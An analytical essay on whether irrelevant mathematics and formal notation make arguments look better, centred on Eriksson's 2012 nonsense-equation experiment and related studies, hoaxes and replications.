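# Irrelevant mathematics and formal notation as boosts to perceived argument quality

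## What counts as irrelevant mathematics in an argument

Mathematics in an argument is irrelevant if it does not support the conclusion, whether or not it is correct. There is some evidence that it still makes readers think better of the work. In *The nonsense math effect*, Eriksson (2012) reported that people with postgraduate degrees tended to rate a research abstract higher when it ended with an unrelated equation, unless their degrees were in a scientific or technical field. The worry extends to arguments about trade policy, philosophy and the risks of advanced AI, where formulas and theorems also appear and most readers cannot check them.

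Eriksson moved from pure mathematics into social science in mid-career and disliked how some of his new colleagues used equations. He complained that they used equations to make points that simple logic would have made better, mistook properties of a model for properties of the real world, and added equations to look impressive. These are different complaints, and it helps to separate them before asking how readers respond.

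### Four cases

Take the formula that a mathematician supposedly once put to the philosopher Denis Diderot, a story that comes up again below:

$$\frac{a+b^n}{z}=x, \quad \text{therefore God exists.}$$

The formula is sound algebra that gives a rule for getting x from four other numbers, but it has no bearing on God or anything else until somebody says what the letters stand for. Eriksson's equation had the same problem. It came from a paper on reaction times, where it meant something, and he added it to abstracts about food-sharing and about ex-prisoners looking for work, where its symbols matched nothing. A commenter on *Prestigious nonsense, tendentious frames*, a post about the experiment on the linguistics blog Language Log, objected that the mathematics was not meaningless, only unconnected with the paper. The commenter was right, so "meaningless in its context" is the accurate description.

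Restatement is a different thing. Another commenter under the same post quotes Bertrand Russell's joke that he could get away with plain English because everybody knew he could use mathematical logic if he chose. Russell's example was "Some people marry their deceased wives' sisters", which comes out in notation as something like

$$\exists x\,\exists y\,\exists z\,\big(\mathrm{Wife}(y,x)\wedge \mathrm{Dead}(y)\wedge \mathrm{Sister}(z,y)\wedge \mathrm{Married}(x,z)\big)$$

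or, read aloud: there are an x, a y and a z such that y was x's wife, y is dead, z is y's sister, and x married z. Whatever reason one had to believe the English sentence is all the reason one has to believe the formula. This isn't always wasted effort. Writing the thing out shows, for instance, that the formula leaves open whether the wife died before the second wedding, a point that English speakers settle by common sense. But being precise about a claim is not evidence for it. The spoof paper *From Zero to Hero* (2023) takes the practice to its end point, with a program that automatically over-complicates the equations in a manuscript in order to win over reviewers.

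A correct theorem is also irrelevant when it doesn't bear on the claim it is used to support. The no free lunch theorem in machine learning is a standard example. Roughly, it states that no learning method beats any other when results are averaged over all possible problems with equal weight. Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, observe that people commonly invoke it to justify heuristic methods that come without guarantees, although the theorem does not rule out learning procedures that have them. The problems people want solved are not an even sample of all possible problems, most of which look like random noise, so the averaging need not apply to them. Gödel's incompleteness theorem is often misused in the same way. The Language Log post quotes Yeats, who was sure that Russell must be wrong about everything but lacked the mathematics to prove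 it. In the comments, during a discussion of people being impressed by mathematics, one reader claimed that Gödel had proved exactly what Yeats wanted, and another replied that the theorem has nothing to do with it.

Finally, in some arguments the mathematics is the only reason to believe the conclusion. Suppose one person in 10,000 has a disease, and a test catches 99% of the people who have it and wrongly flags 1% of the people who don't. Only about 1% of the people who test positive are ill, although it sounds as if almost all of them would be. Among a million people, 100 have the disease and 99 of them test positive, but so do 9,999 of the 999,900 healthy people, so only 99 of the 10,098 positive results come from people who are ill.

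A rough way to tell this last case from the others is to ask what would happen to the conclusion if the mathematics were wrong. An error in the disease calculation would matter a good deal. By contrast, the paper that introduced Adam, an algorithm for training neural networks, reported strong experimental results and also offered a theorem about convergence, according to Lipton and Steinhardt. The theorem covered only convex problems, where an algorithm can't get stuck at a low point that isn't the lowest, though the paper was mainly concerned with problems that are not convex. Other researchers later showed that the proof was incorrect, but this did not change the experimental results.

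Lipton and Steinhardt call this "mathiness", a term from the economist Paul Romer for writing that mixes words and symbols but leaves room for slippage between the two. Steinhardt admits that a passage of his on "staged strong Doeblin chains" had little to do with the algorithm he was proposing. Lipton recalls an experienced colleague telling him, early in his PhD, that a paper needed more equations because reviewers respond to them. These examples don't show how common the practice is.

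A meaningless equation, a restatement and a misapplied theorem can all impress a reader, but presumably for different reasons. A reader may assume that the symbols in a meaningless equation stand for something a better-trained person could name. A restatement has real content, and the reader may mistake the effort of decoding it for depth. A misapplied theorem seems the hardest to catch because the reader is partly right to trust it. The theorem is true, and a mathematician could check every line of its proof without finding the error, which is in how the theorem is applied. Eriksson tested only a meaningless equation, so his result applies to the other two by analogy at best.

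### From a theorem to the world

Every theorem is a conditional statement. If certain assumptions hold, then a certain conclusion holds. The proof establishes that whole "if... then" and leaves open whether the assumptions are true of anything in particular. An argument that starts from a theorem and ends with a claim about some real thing therefore needs another step:

1. Anything that satisfies assumptions A has property C. (This is the theorem.)
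2. This thing satisfies A.
3. So this thing has property C.

The claim in line 2 is a bridging premise. Supporting it requires observation or an argument about what the terms mean. It can be very doubtful even when line 1 is beyond dispute. Authors often leave it out or put it in a clause beginning with "assuming".

The US government's tariff formula of April 2025 makes a good worked example because the algebra is so short. The US Trade Representative's text, which RegFollower reproduces, takes m as American imports from a country and x as American exports to it. A tariff increase of Δτ pushes import prices up by a fraction φ of itself. Buyers respond to higher prices by importing less, and the strength of that response is ε, a negative number. Imports therefore change by Δτ·ε·φ·m. Trade balances when exports equal the new level of imports, that is, when

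$$x = m + \Delta\tau\,\varepsilon\,\varphi\,m, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta\tau=\frac{x-m}{\varepsilon\,\varphi\,m}.$$

This follows from the set-up, but the set-up assumes that offsetting effects through exchange rates and the rest of the economy are small enough to ignore. That assumption is the bridging premise, and algebra cannot establish it because it is a claim about economies. The think tank AEI objected that a trade deficit also depends on capital flows, supply chains, comparative advantage and geography. WBHM's *How much will tariffs raise prices?* was less critical. It noted that the mathematics was not simply invented, since tariffs do raise prices and people do buy less when prices rise, but it objected that the formula treats every trading partner and every product, from bananas to computers, the same way.

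The same formula is also a restatement. Officials set ε at 4 (dropping the minus sign) and φ at 0.25. Axios' *How to read the White House's tariff formula* (2025) noted that these multiply to 1, so the formula just divides the trade deficit by imports. If a country sells the United States $100 billion of goods and buys $60 billion, the answer is 40%. In principle, though, the values of ε and φ could affect the result. The government's own text mentions recent evidence that the long-run value of ε is nearer 2, which would have doubled every rate, and AEI argued that the published formula contained an error that inflated the results fourfold. The four cases are therefore better thought of as descriptions of what mathematics does at a given point in an argument than as categories for whole formulas.

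Two kinds of theorem that people cite in arguments about AI risk need the same kind of bridging premises. Coherence theorems are supposed to show that an agent whose choices break certain rules is open to exploitation, or that an agent who follows the rules acts as if maximising expected utility (the sum of the values of an option's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability). Power-seeking theorems give conditions under which most goals of a certain class favour actions that keep more options open. Neither kind of theorem shows whether real AI systems meet its assumptions.

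### Judging an argument good and believing it

Perceived quality is how good a reader judges an argument or study to be. Irrelevant mathematics is a concern because this judgment can differ from actual quality. It can also differ from whether the reader believes the conclusion. Many people admire a clever argument for the existence of God but remain atheists, and a reader can think a study was badly done while being sure that its finding is true.

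Eriksson asked participants to rate research quality from 0 to 100, but did not ask whether they believed the findings. The higher ratings therefore show that an equation made the research look better to some readers, but not whether it made anyone more confident that, say, a criminal record makes it harder to find a job. It would be natural for a better impression of the research to increase belief in its findings, at least a little, but that needs separate evidence. The difference is most important for arguments with practical stakes, where people's beliefs matter more than their ratings.

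### Euler, Diderot and Sokal

People suspected that formulas could intimidate people long before any experiment tested the idea. The usual example is a story about Diderot's visit to the court of Catherine the Great in 1773–74. In the popular version, Diderot spread atheism among the courtiers until Catherine had the mathematician Leonhard Euler announce an algebraic proof of God's existence. Euler recited the formula quoted earlier and demanded a reply. Diderot, who knew no algebra, stood speechless while the court laughed, and then asked to go home to France.

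The sources support little of this story. Gillings (1954), in *The So-Called Euler-Diderot Incident*, traced it to a single authority, the memoirs that Dieudonné Thiébault published in 1804 about his years in Berlin. Thiébault reported it as a story that people in the north believed at the time, and he expressly declined to vouch for any of it. He did not name the mathematician, although Gillings grants that the description seems to fit Euler. In Thiébault's account, Diderot sees that the proof is worthless and is embarrassed because he discovers that the court has set him up.

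The English mathematician Augustus De Morgan added Euler's name to the story in 1872, along with the peals of laughter and the remark that algebra was Hebrew to Diderot. Later writers copied him, including his misreading of the z in the formula as an n, but changed Hebrew to Chinese and then Arabic. Diderot had written on the involute of the circle and on vibrating strings, and the biographical page *Denis Diderot* dates his first mathematical memoirs to 1748, a quarter of a century before the trip. *The Euler-Diderot Encounter* reproduces the verdict of the historian Dirk Struik, who thought it a bad anecdote because it obscures the characters of both men. Struik also supposed that De Morgan had made up the whole story, but Gillings traced it to an earlier version. Even taken at face value, the earliest version describes a practical joke, not a man awed by algebra.

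Sokal's hoax, by contrast, did happen. In 1996 Alan Sokal, a physicist at New York University, got the cultural studies journal *Social Text* to publish a parody about the political meaning of quantum gravity. One passage of mathematical nonsense connects the axioms of equality and choice in set theory with liberal feminists' concern for equality and for being "pro-choice". The axiom of equality says that two sets are identical if and only if they have the same elements. In Lingua Franca's *Mystery Science Theater* (1996), a collection of responses to the hoax, the philosophers Paul Boghossian and Thomas Nagel explained the axiom of choice as saying that, given any collection of sets that don't overlap, there is a set containing exactly one member of each. Both axioms are sound mathematics, but the passage connects them to politics only through the double meanings of "equality" and "choice".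 In an afterword, *Transgressing the Boundaries* (1996), Sokal listed confusing the technical and everyday senses of words among his devices. He also admitted there that he had managed only a handful of completely meaningless sentences, because he lacked the knack for writing them.

It is hard to say what Sokal's hoax tested. In *A Physicist Experiments With Cultural Studies*, Sokal asked whether a leading journal would publish nonsense that sounded good and flattered the editors' preconceptions. Either feature could explain why the paper was accepted, and so could his standing as a professional physicist. He had no version without the mathematics or with the opposite politics for comparison, and he called the experiment "admittedly uncontrolled".

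Acceptance also doesn't reveal much about what the editors thought of the article. In an explanation quoted by the literary scholar Franco Moretti in Lingua Franca, they said they took it for a scientist's earnest attempt to find support in postmodern philosophy. In Times Higher Education, they added that journals of opinion like theirs do not use peer review. This account is self-serving, but if it is even partly true, they published a paper that they neither rated highly nor believed. The modest reading, which Eriksson shares, is that experienced readers will sometimes put up with a text that makes no sense.

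Hilgartner, in *The Sokal Affair in Context* (1997), compared Sokal's hoax with a similar one by William Epstein, who wanted to know whether social work journals favour papers that confirm their field's basic tenets. According to The Manitoban's *Time’s arrow* (2014), Epstein submitted two versions of a fabricated paper, identical except that in one the social work had helped people and in the other it had not. If journals accepted one version more often, the reported result would be the obvious explanation. Sokal had only one acceptance and nothing to compare it with. To test mathematics the way Epstein tested results, a researcher would add an equation to some copies of a text but not others and ask readers what they think of it. Eriksson did roughly this sixteen years after Sokal's hoax.

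## The 2012 experiment on a meaningless equation

Eriksson wanted readers of research from many fields, and he recruited them through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online jobs for pay. He advertised for users with a postgraduate degree and some experience of reading research reports, and paid them 50 cents for about five minutes' work. The participants were 200 American adults with an average age of 32. By their own account, 88% had a master's degree and 12% a PhD.

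Eriksson first asked participants about their degrees and reading habits. He then told them that conference organisers often have to pick the best research from short abstracts alone, and that he was studying how readers judge abstracts. Each participant read two abstracts and rated the quality of the research in each from 0 to 100. Eriksson also asked them to rate things like importance and interest, to make the task resemble a real selection, but he reports results only for quality.

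Both abstracts came from well-cited papers in good journals, and he chose ones that a non-specialist could follow. The first, about 180 words long, reported a test of whether the Meriam of the Torres Strait in Australia share food as a kind of insurance, giving in good times so as to receive in bad ones. Most of the findings didn't fit that explanation (over 80% of sharing relationships between households ran one way). The second, about 120 words long, described an experiment in which matched pairs of people applied for real entry-level jobs, and a criminal record turned out to be a major barrier to getting one.

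Each participant saw one of these abstracts as published. The other ended with an extra sentence, which announced a mathematical model of "sequential effects" and gave this equation for it in brackets:

$$T_{PP} = T_0 - fT_0d_f^2 - fT_Pd_f$$

### Where the sentence came from

Soetens, Deboeck and Hueting (1984), in *Automatic Aftereffects in Two-Choice Reaction Time*, studied people who had to press one of two keys as soon as one of two lights came on. When the lights follow each other very quickly, people tend to respond faster to a light that has just appeared. In the model, $T_0$ is the time a response takes when nothing before it helps or hinders, $f$ is the proportion by which one flash speeds up the response to the next flash of the same light, and $d_f$ is the factor by which that help shrinks before the next flash. If P is one of the lights, $T_P$ is the response time after one flash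 of P and $T_{PP}$ is the time after two in a row:

$$T_{PP} = T_0 - \frac{fT_0}{d_f^2} - \frac{fT_P}{d_f}$$

The help from the earlier flash has faded over two intervals, so its $d_f$ is squared, while the help from the later flash has faded over only one.

Eriksson's version multiplies by $d_f$ where the original divides. This is harmless if $d_f$ now stands for the fraction of the help that survives. But with the values that Soetens and colleagues used as an illustration ($f = 0.5$, $d_f = 3$), the original gives a response time of about 81% of $T_0$, while Eriksson's version gives a negative one, which would mean that people pressed the key before the light came on. His participants could not have known this. A January 2013 post on the political science site Good Authority printed the equation without its minus signs and wrongly described the source as a mathematics paper.

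### Why the two groups saw different altered abstracts

Eriksson made two versions of the questionnaire and randomly gave each to 100 people. One version had the equation on the food-sharing abstract, and the other had it on the abstract about ex-prisoners. If everyone had seen the equation on the food-sharing abstract, a higher rating for that abstract could have meant only that people preferred the study. He calculated each participant's rating advantage, which is their rating of the abstract with the equation minus their rating of the abstract without it.

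Call the average ratings that the two abstracts would get without the equation F (food-sharing) and E (ex-prisoners), and let m be the number of points that the added sentence is worth. The average rating advantage in each group should then be

$$\text{equation on food-sharing: } F + m - E, \qquad \text{equation on ex-prisoners: } E + m - F.$$

The average of these is m, whatever F and E are. Suppose people rate the ex-prisoner study 10 points higher and the sentence adds 5 points. The first group's average advantage is then −5 and the second group's is 15, which average to 5. Subtracting one of a person's ratings from the other also removes differences in generosity between people, so somebody who rates everything about 90 counts the same as somebody who rates everything about 40.

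This works for the sample as a whole because the groups were the same size. It may not work as well within a single field, and Eriksson does not report how many people in each field got each version. If 10 of the 16 participants with medical degrees got one version and 6 got the other, a quarter of any difference between the abstracts would remain in their average. A 10-point difference would leave 2.5 points, nearly as much as the advantage he found in medicine.

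Eriksson also concluded that the sentence helped both abstracts about equally, because the two groups' rating advantages did not differ significantly (p = .18). This doesn't quite follow. If the sentence is worth $m_F$ points on one abstract and $m_E$ on the other, the difference between the groups is

$$(F + m_F - E) - (E + m_E - F) = 2(F - E) + (m_F - m_E).$$

So if people liked the food-sharing abstract 5 points less but the sentence helped it 10 points more, the two groups would have the same results. This problem doesn't affect the 4.7-point average in his results, which would still be the average of the sentence's effects on the two abstracts.

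### The results

The group sizes, means and standard deviations below are Eriksson's, and the other columns are calculated from them. The standard deviation measures how much the rating advantage varied from person to person. The 95% confidence interval is roughly the range of true averages that fit the data reasonably well.

| Field of degree | Participants | Mean rating advantage | Standard deviation | 95% confidence interval | Mean in standard deviations |
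|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 | 19.2 | −5.9 to 3.3 | −0.07 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 | 16.0 | −5.5 to 11.5 | 0.19 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 | 21.2 | 2.0 to 11.2 | 0.31 |
| Other (e.g. education) | 31 | 13.9 | 23.3 | 5.4 to 22.4 | 0.60 |
| All | 200 | 4.7 | 21.0 | 1.8 to 7.6 | 0.22 |

The 4.7-point advantage is probably not due to chance in who took part, but it is small compared with the variation between people, at about 0.22 standard deviations (4.7 / 21.0). If the advantages roughly follow a bell curve, about 59 people in 100 would rate the abstract with the equation higher, compared with 50 in 100 if the equation had no effect.

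Augusteijn, Wicherts and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of manuscript characteristics on quality assessment of scientific manuscripts*, asked 800 psychology academics and students to rate an abstract that described a study of either 54 or 540 people. The larger sample raised the ratings by about a fifth of a standard deviation. Eriksson's figure for the meaningless equation, 0.22, is about the same, but the two are in different units. Augusteijn and colleagues compared ratings by different people, while Eriksson's figure comes from differences between two ratings by the same person. Converting it would require the correlation between the two ratings, which Eriksson does not report, and the converted figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

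The overall figure also depends on the 31 people in the "other" category, who made up less than a sixth of the participants but contributed almost half of the total advantage. Among the remaining 169, the average advantage is 3.0, with a confidence interval from about 0 to 6. The 31 belong in the analysis, since Eriksson's prediction was about people outside the hard sciences. But "other" covers any field that didn't fit elsewhere, and education is the only example he gives, so it is hard to say what sort of reader was most impressed.

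The difference between fields is better supported. The average advantage was 7.9 points higher in the humanities and social sciences than in mathematics, science and technology (confidence interval about 1 to 14), and Eriksson's test across all four fields was also significant (p = .006). He had predicted a difference in this direction, but he says that something about the participants other than their mathematical training might be responsible.

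According to *The nonsense maths effect* (2013), a short article in the online mathematics magazine Plus, the people with degrees in mathematics, science and technology "weren't fooled". That goes slightly beyond the data, because Eriksson didn't ask whether anybody had noticed that the equation made no sense. If most of them had noticed, one might expect them to rate the abstract lower, but their average advantage was only slightly below zero, at −1.3. Perhaps they skipped the sentence, or perhaps some of them rated the abstract higher because of it and others lower. Their advantages varied nearly as much as everyone else's, which is compatible with either explanation.

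### Sixteen people with medical degrees

In his summary of the paper, Eriksson groups medicine with mathematics, science and technology as fields where he did not find the effect. This is literally true, since the average of 3.0 points in medicine was not significantly different from zero. But readers may conclude that people with medical degrees are immune, which a sample of 16 is too small to show. The interval from −5.5 to 11.5 includes both zero and an effect well above the one in the humanities and social sciences.

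With 16 medical participants and this much variation, he was unlikely to detect an effect of the size he was looking for. Their average would have had to exceed about 8.5 points to be significant, so even the humanities and social science group's average of 6.6 would not have been enough. The medical participants' actual average was almost exactly halfway between that group's and the scientists'.

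The Good Authority post made the opposite mistake and listed people with medical degrees among those whom the equation impressed, adding that this was disturbing. The experiment provides almost no evidence about medicine either way. The interval for the 69 people in mathematics, science and technology is narrower, and is compatible with an advantage of up to about 3 points but not with one of 6.6.

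### What the extra sentence added

It is natural to read the result as showing that an equation impresses people. But the altered abstract differed from the original by a whole sentence, and the sentence also states in plain English that somebody developed a mathematical model. A reader could skip the symbols entirely and still come away thinking that the researchers had done more work. One commenter at Language Log put the effect down to the word "model", which he called the most magical word in science. (The food-sharing abstract already had the word in it, though without any mathematics.)

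Length by itself can also raise ratings. Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2025), in *Peer reviews of peer reviews*, took ten reviews of papers submitted to the machine learning conference NeurIPS and padded them with filler and repetition, nearly tripling their average length from 268 to 755 words. They showed 458 experienced reviewers either an original or a padded version. The padded reviews scored 4.29 out of 7 on average and the originals 3.73. Eriksson added only nine words and an equation to abstracts of 120 and 180 words, so length is unlikely to explain all of the effect. Still, a short sentence announcing extra research might raise ratings more than a long stretch of filler.

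Two more versions of the abstracts would have helped show whether the equation itself raised the ratings. In one, the added sentence would mention the model but leave out the equation. Eriksson already had such a sentence, because the abstract by Soetens and colleagues opens with almost the same words and no symbols. In the other, a sentence of similar length would describe equally irrelevant work with no mathematics in it, such as a set of interviews. If all three additions raised ratings by the same amount, the effect would not depend on mathematics. If the two sentences about a model raised ratings equally, and more than the one about interviews, the equation itself would add nothing. Eriksson's data fit any of these outcomes, and even if the equation raised ratings the most, there would be several possible explanations.

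Also, no group rated both abstracts without the equation, so the experiment can't show whether the equation raised the rating of the abstract that contained it or made the other look worse by comparison. This matters for applying the result because people often read an argument on its own. A partial check is to look only at the abstract each participant rated first. *Hedges, mottes, and baileys*, a study of how causal and statistical wording affects the perceived quality of research, includes this check. The effect of wording was about as large in the first ratings as in all of them, which suggests that comparison had not inflated it. Eriksson reports no such analysis.

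The experiment also tested only one equation. The confidence intervals allow for the possibility that another 200 people would have answered differently, but not that another equation would have had a different effect. This one has subscripts and a squared term, and its symbols aren't explained. A simple percentage formula might impress nobody, and a page of proofs might impress people more or put them off. The two abstracts are a narrow sample too, since both describe studies of human behaviour by social scientists. Mark Liberman, the linguist who wrote the Language Log post, took the experiment to show that irrelevant mathematics can sometimes impress people who don't understand it, not that it always does or that it has much influence on what the public believes about science.

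### Who the participants were

The pay of fifty cents for five minutes works out to six dollars an hour. Another Language Log commenter pointed out that this was below the minimum wage and wondered how seriously anyone would have taken the task. Carelessness alone can't produce the result, because people who click at random will favour the abstract with the equation about half the time, which pulls the average advantage towards zero. But people in a hurry may also rely on whatever stands out, such as an equation. Someone who reads an abstract carefully, with something at stake, might be less affected.

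Eriksson also had to take the participants' word for their degrees, and he had told them in advance which answer would get them the job. In four studies on Mechanical Turk, Chandler and Paolacci (2017, *Lie for a Dime*) found that a substantial number of people misstate their characteristics to meet eligibility requirements. The problem is worst when few people qualify. If 100 of 1,000 workers have a postgraduate degree and one in ten of the other 900 pretends to have one, a study that admits everyone who claims a degree will get 90 impostors along with the 100 graduates, even though more than nine in ten workers are honest. These figures are invented, and nobody knows how many impostors Eriksson had.

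It is unclear which way impostors would push the results. Any postgraduate degree qualified, so they had no reason to prefer one field over another. If they picked fields at random, they would make the groups more alike, and the real difference between scientists and everybody else would be larger than the measured difference. If many of them chose "other", they might account for some of the 13.9 points there. Either way, the results would be partly about people without postgraduate degrees, which makes them a weaker guide to academics. The Good Authority post at first called the participants "scholars", but its author corrected this in a postscript and called the experiment at best a pilot study for drawing conclusions about academia. He wanted it repeated with scholars from a single discipline judging work in their own area.

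Eriksson found that the effect was at least as strong among participants who said they had read more than 100 research reports as among those who said they had read between 10 and 100, and taking experience into account did not change his main results. But participants reported their own experience, and 68 claimed to have read more than 100 reports although only 24 claimed a PhD. People can also read many reports without checking the mathematics in them, especially in fields that use little of it. He doesn't give the averages for the two groups, but with 68 people in one, 108 in the other and the usual amount of variation, the margin of error on the difference between them would be about 6 points either way. The experienced readers could therefore have been somewhat less susceptible without the experiment showing it.

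## Later tests: replications, related cues and opposite results

Nobody seems to have published a direct replication of Eriksson's experiment (a repeat with new participants). A general web search and a PubMed search turn up none, but such searches can easily miss a student thesis or results that someone posted on the Open Science Framework (a site where researchers deposit data and materials) and never wrote up.

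If the true average advantage is as large as the one Eriksson found, a replication with about 160 participants would have a four-in-five chance of a significant result and would cost $80 at his rate of pay. A careful researcher would want more participants, because first reports of an effect tend to overstate it. Researchers are less likely to write up a study that happened to find a small difference. If the true advantage is half the reported one, the same chance of a significant result requires more than 600 participants.

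For now, the closest evidence comes from studies of other features that make a text look scientific, and from studies of what happens to scientific papers with many equations.

### Charts and a chemical formula

Tal and Wansink (2014), in *Blinded with science*, gave people a short text about a new drug against the common cold. In their first experiment, with 61 Americans recruited online, the text reported that the drug cut the share of people who fell ill from 87% to 47%. Some participants also saw a two-bar chart of the same two numbers. Of the 31 people who saw only the text, 10 said that the medication did not really reduce illness. Of the 29 who saw the chart, only 1 did. These counts come from Dragicevic and Jansen's later attempt to reproduce the result, *Blinded with Science or Informed by Charts?* (2018).

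The second experiment used 56 students and a smaller reduction, from 83% to 63%. This time the version without a chart had an extra sentence repeating both percentages in numerals, so that both groups saw them twice. The chart still raised belief in the drug, and more so among people who said they believed in science. Tal and Wansink concluded that the chart worked by making the text look scientific.

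Such a chart is a restatement, in the terms used earlier. Their third experiment, with 57 people, is closer to Eriksson's. It added a chemical formula, C₂₁H₂₉FO₅, and belief in the drug rose again. The formula gives the number of carbon, hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen atoms in a molecule, which doesn't help an ordinary reader judge whether the drug prevents colds.

Dragicevic and Jansen suspected that the charts had simply helped people understand how well the drug worked. Tal and Wansink had tried to rule this out by asking the students, about half an hour later, by what percentage the drug reduced illness. The two groups did about equally well. But the answer, twenty, was the only round number in the text, so a student could remember it without knowing whether it was a large reduction. The test was also so small that, by Dragicevic and Jansen's calculation, its results are compatible with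 anything from 17 percentage points fewer correct answers in the chart group to 30 points more.

In four experiments, they first asked participants about the drug in the same way as Tal and Wansink, then added a test of their own. They asked participants to imagine 20 people who would all catch a cold without the drug, and to estimate how many would still catch one with it. If the drug cuts the rate from 87% to 47%, the answer is 20 × 47/87, or about 11. If it cuts the rate from 83% to 63%, the answer is about 15.

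| Experiment | Participants | Reduction in colds | Belief in the drug | Size of error with the chart, relative to error without it (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 123, from 32 countries | 87% to 47% | 87% believed it worked with the chart, 90% without | 0.65 (0.44 to 0.98) |
| 2 | 164, international | 83% to 63% | No clear difference | 0.91 (0.63 to 1.35) |
| 3 | 176, international | 83% to 63% | No clear difference | 0.78 (0.55 to 1.08) |
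| 4 | 160, United States | 83% to 63% | Lower with the chart | 0.97 (0.69 to 1.42) |

Across all 623 participants, those who saw the chart probably understood the drug's effect slightly better and believed in the drug slightly less. Because Dragicevic and Jansen found no increase in belief, they couldn't say whether better understanding explained the original result.

In the first experiment, the chart may have had little room to increase belief, since 90% of the people without one already believed that the drug worked. That doesn't explain the result of the second, where people without a chart gave an average rating of 6.5 on a scale from 1 to 9. The corresponding average in Tal and Wansink's study was 4.7. The two sets of results seem to differ most among people who saw only text, and Dragicevic and Jansen admit that they cannot explain why. Perhaps Tal and Wansink's small text-only groups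 happened to contain many sceptics.

It is also odd that the chart lowered belief among the Americans in the fourth experiment. Dragicevic and Jansen wrote to some of the participants with surprising answers, and three who had seen the chart replied. Two of them thought the reduction was too small to call the drug effective and might be due to a small sample or to something the researchers hadn't controlled for. One bar of the chart was labelled "Control", which may have reminded people that they were looking at a clinical trial, which they could criticise. Three replies can't establish this, but it is reasonable to guess that a scientific-looking addition sometimes makes readers more critical. Averages alone would not show this if other readers were impressed.

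Dragicevic and Jansen did not test the chemical formula, because their interest was in charts. This is easy to miss. FORRT's *Blinded with science*, an entry in a database of replication attempts, lists their paper as the only replication of Tal and Wansink and gives the outcome as "failed". That is right about the charts, but nobody in that record has tried to repeat the formula experiment, which is the one that matters most here. (FORRT's *Has this study been replicated?*, the database's front page, warns that its coverage is incomplete.)

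The formula result also calls for caution because Cornell University found in 2018 that Wansink, who studied eating habits there, had committed academic misconduct. Journals have retracted more than a dozen of his other papers. This doesn't show that anything was wrong with the drug experiments, and Tal was the first author. Still, it would be unwise to rely on a single experiment with 57 people when the two reported alongside it did not hold up.

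The failure to replicate the chart effect should lower confidence in Eriksson's result somewhat, since both original studies used a small sample and a cue that looks scientific. But the charts showed relevant numbers, while Eriksson's equation was meaningless. Tal and Wansink's participants also judged whether a drug worked, while Eriksson's judged the quality of research. Finally, each of Dragicevic and Jansen's participants saw only one version of the text, so if Eriksson's equation worked mainly by contrast with the other abstract, a design like theirs would not detect the effect.

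### Irrelevant neuroscience

Researchers have given more attention to a similar claim about neuroscience. Weisberg and colleagues (2008), in *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, reported that adding neuroscience made explanations of psychological findings more satisfying to non-experts, even though the neuroscience, like Eriksson's equation, was irrelevant.

Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024), in *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment*, tried to replicate the effect with undergraduates, partly to make them aware of it. Unlike participants in earlier studies, the students gave their highest ratings to good explanations without superfluous neuroscience. The researchers then designed and preregistered an online study with 430 people to examine how the effect depends on the reader's expertise and the quality of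 the explanation.

Eriksson could not test whether an equation helps bad research more than good, because both of his abstracts came from well-cited papers. If it mostly helps bad research, the effect is more worrying than his average suggests, because the equation would be hiding faults. If irrelevant additions make good work look worse, as the classroom result tentatively suggests for neuroscience, his average may not apply to good work in general.

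### Fewer citations for papers with more equations

Stephen Hawking was told that every equation in *A Brief History of Time* would halve its sales, but he included one anyway. Fawcett and Higginson (2012), in *Heavy use of equations impedes communication among biologists*, quote the story because they found a milder version of the same pattern in scientific journals, whose readers might be expected to be less put off by equations.

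They counted the equations set on their own lines in all 649 papers that three leading journals of ecology and evolution published in 1998. Most papers had none, and the average was 0.43 per page. They then looked up how many citations each paper had received by May 2011, excluding self-citations. The papers averaged about 45 citations each, with a range from 0 to 374.

Their statistical model multiplies a paper's expected citations by a constant factor for each additional equation per page. For equations in the main text the factor is 0.72, so a paper with d equations per page should get

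$$C(d) = C(0)\times 0.72^{\,d}$$

citations, where C(0) is what a similar paper without equations would get. One equation per page means 28% fewer citations and two mean about 48% fewer. The factor for a single equation in a whole ten-page paper is $0.72^{0.1}$, or a loss of about 3%, so the model predicts nothing like the collapse in sales that Hawking had to worry about.

Fawcett and Higginson also separated the citations by whether the citing paper was theoretical. They counted a paper as theoretical if its title or abstract contained the word "model" or a variant of it, apart from some common uses such as "model organism". In a check of 200 papers, this rule classified 84.5% correctly. The figures below are their estimates, converted to percentages.

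| Change in citations for each additional equation per page | Equations in the main text (95% confidence interval) | Equations in an appendix (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| All citations | −28% (−43% to −8%) | −1% (−35% to +52%) |
| Citations by non-theoretical papers | −35% (−50% to −16%) | +7% (−32% to +70%) |
| Citations by theoretical papers | −4% (−27% to +26%) | −2% (−40% to +61%) |

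The loss of citations came from non-theoretical papers, which made up nearly four fifths of the citing papers. Theorists cited papers with many equations about as often as papers with few. They seemed to favour long papers dense with equations, although the evidence was weaker when Fawcett and Higginson looked only at the main text.

Among the 247 papers with at least one equation, Fawcett and Higginson again found 28% fewer citations for each additional equation per page in the main text. The pattern therefore isn't just a difference between papers with and without mathematics.

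Fawcett and Higginson say that equations in an appendix have no effect on citations, and suggest moving some of them there. An appendix may well be a safer place for an equation, but their data don't establish this. The interval for appendices runs from a loss of 35% to a gain of 52%, which includes the 28% loss they found for the main text. If the two estimates are treated as roughly independent, the difference between them is only about 1.3 times its standard error, which could easily be due to chance. For non-theoretical citations, the evidence for a difference is stronger but still borderline.

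### Do the equations cause the loss?

The analysis assumes that equations have the same effect in all three journals. Gibbons (2012), in *Do not throw equations out with the theory bathwater*, doubted this because The American Naturalist publishes more theory than Proceedings of the Royal Society B. When he let the effect differ between journals, the model fitted substantially better, even allowing for its extra complexity. In this model, each additional equation per page in The American Naturalist was associated with 2.1 times as many citations.

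That number is hard to take at face value, because it would mean that a paper with three equations per page gets about nine times as many citations as a paper with none (2.1³ ≈ 9.3). Only 121 of the papers came from that journal, and Gibbons's letter gives no confidence interval. His model also lets the effect change with the length of the paper, so the factor may not describe a paper of ordinary length. Fawcett and Higginson's model has a similar term, and the same caution may apply to their 28%. Gibbons does show that the loss of citations may vary across journals, and it could plausibly disappear in a journal whose readers expect theory.

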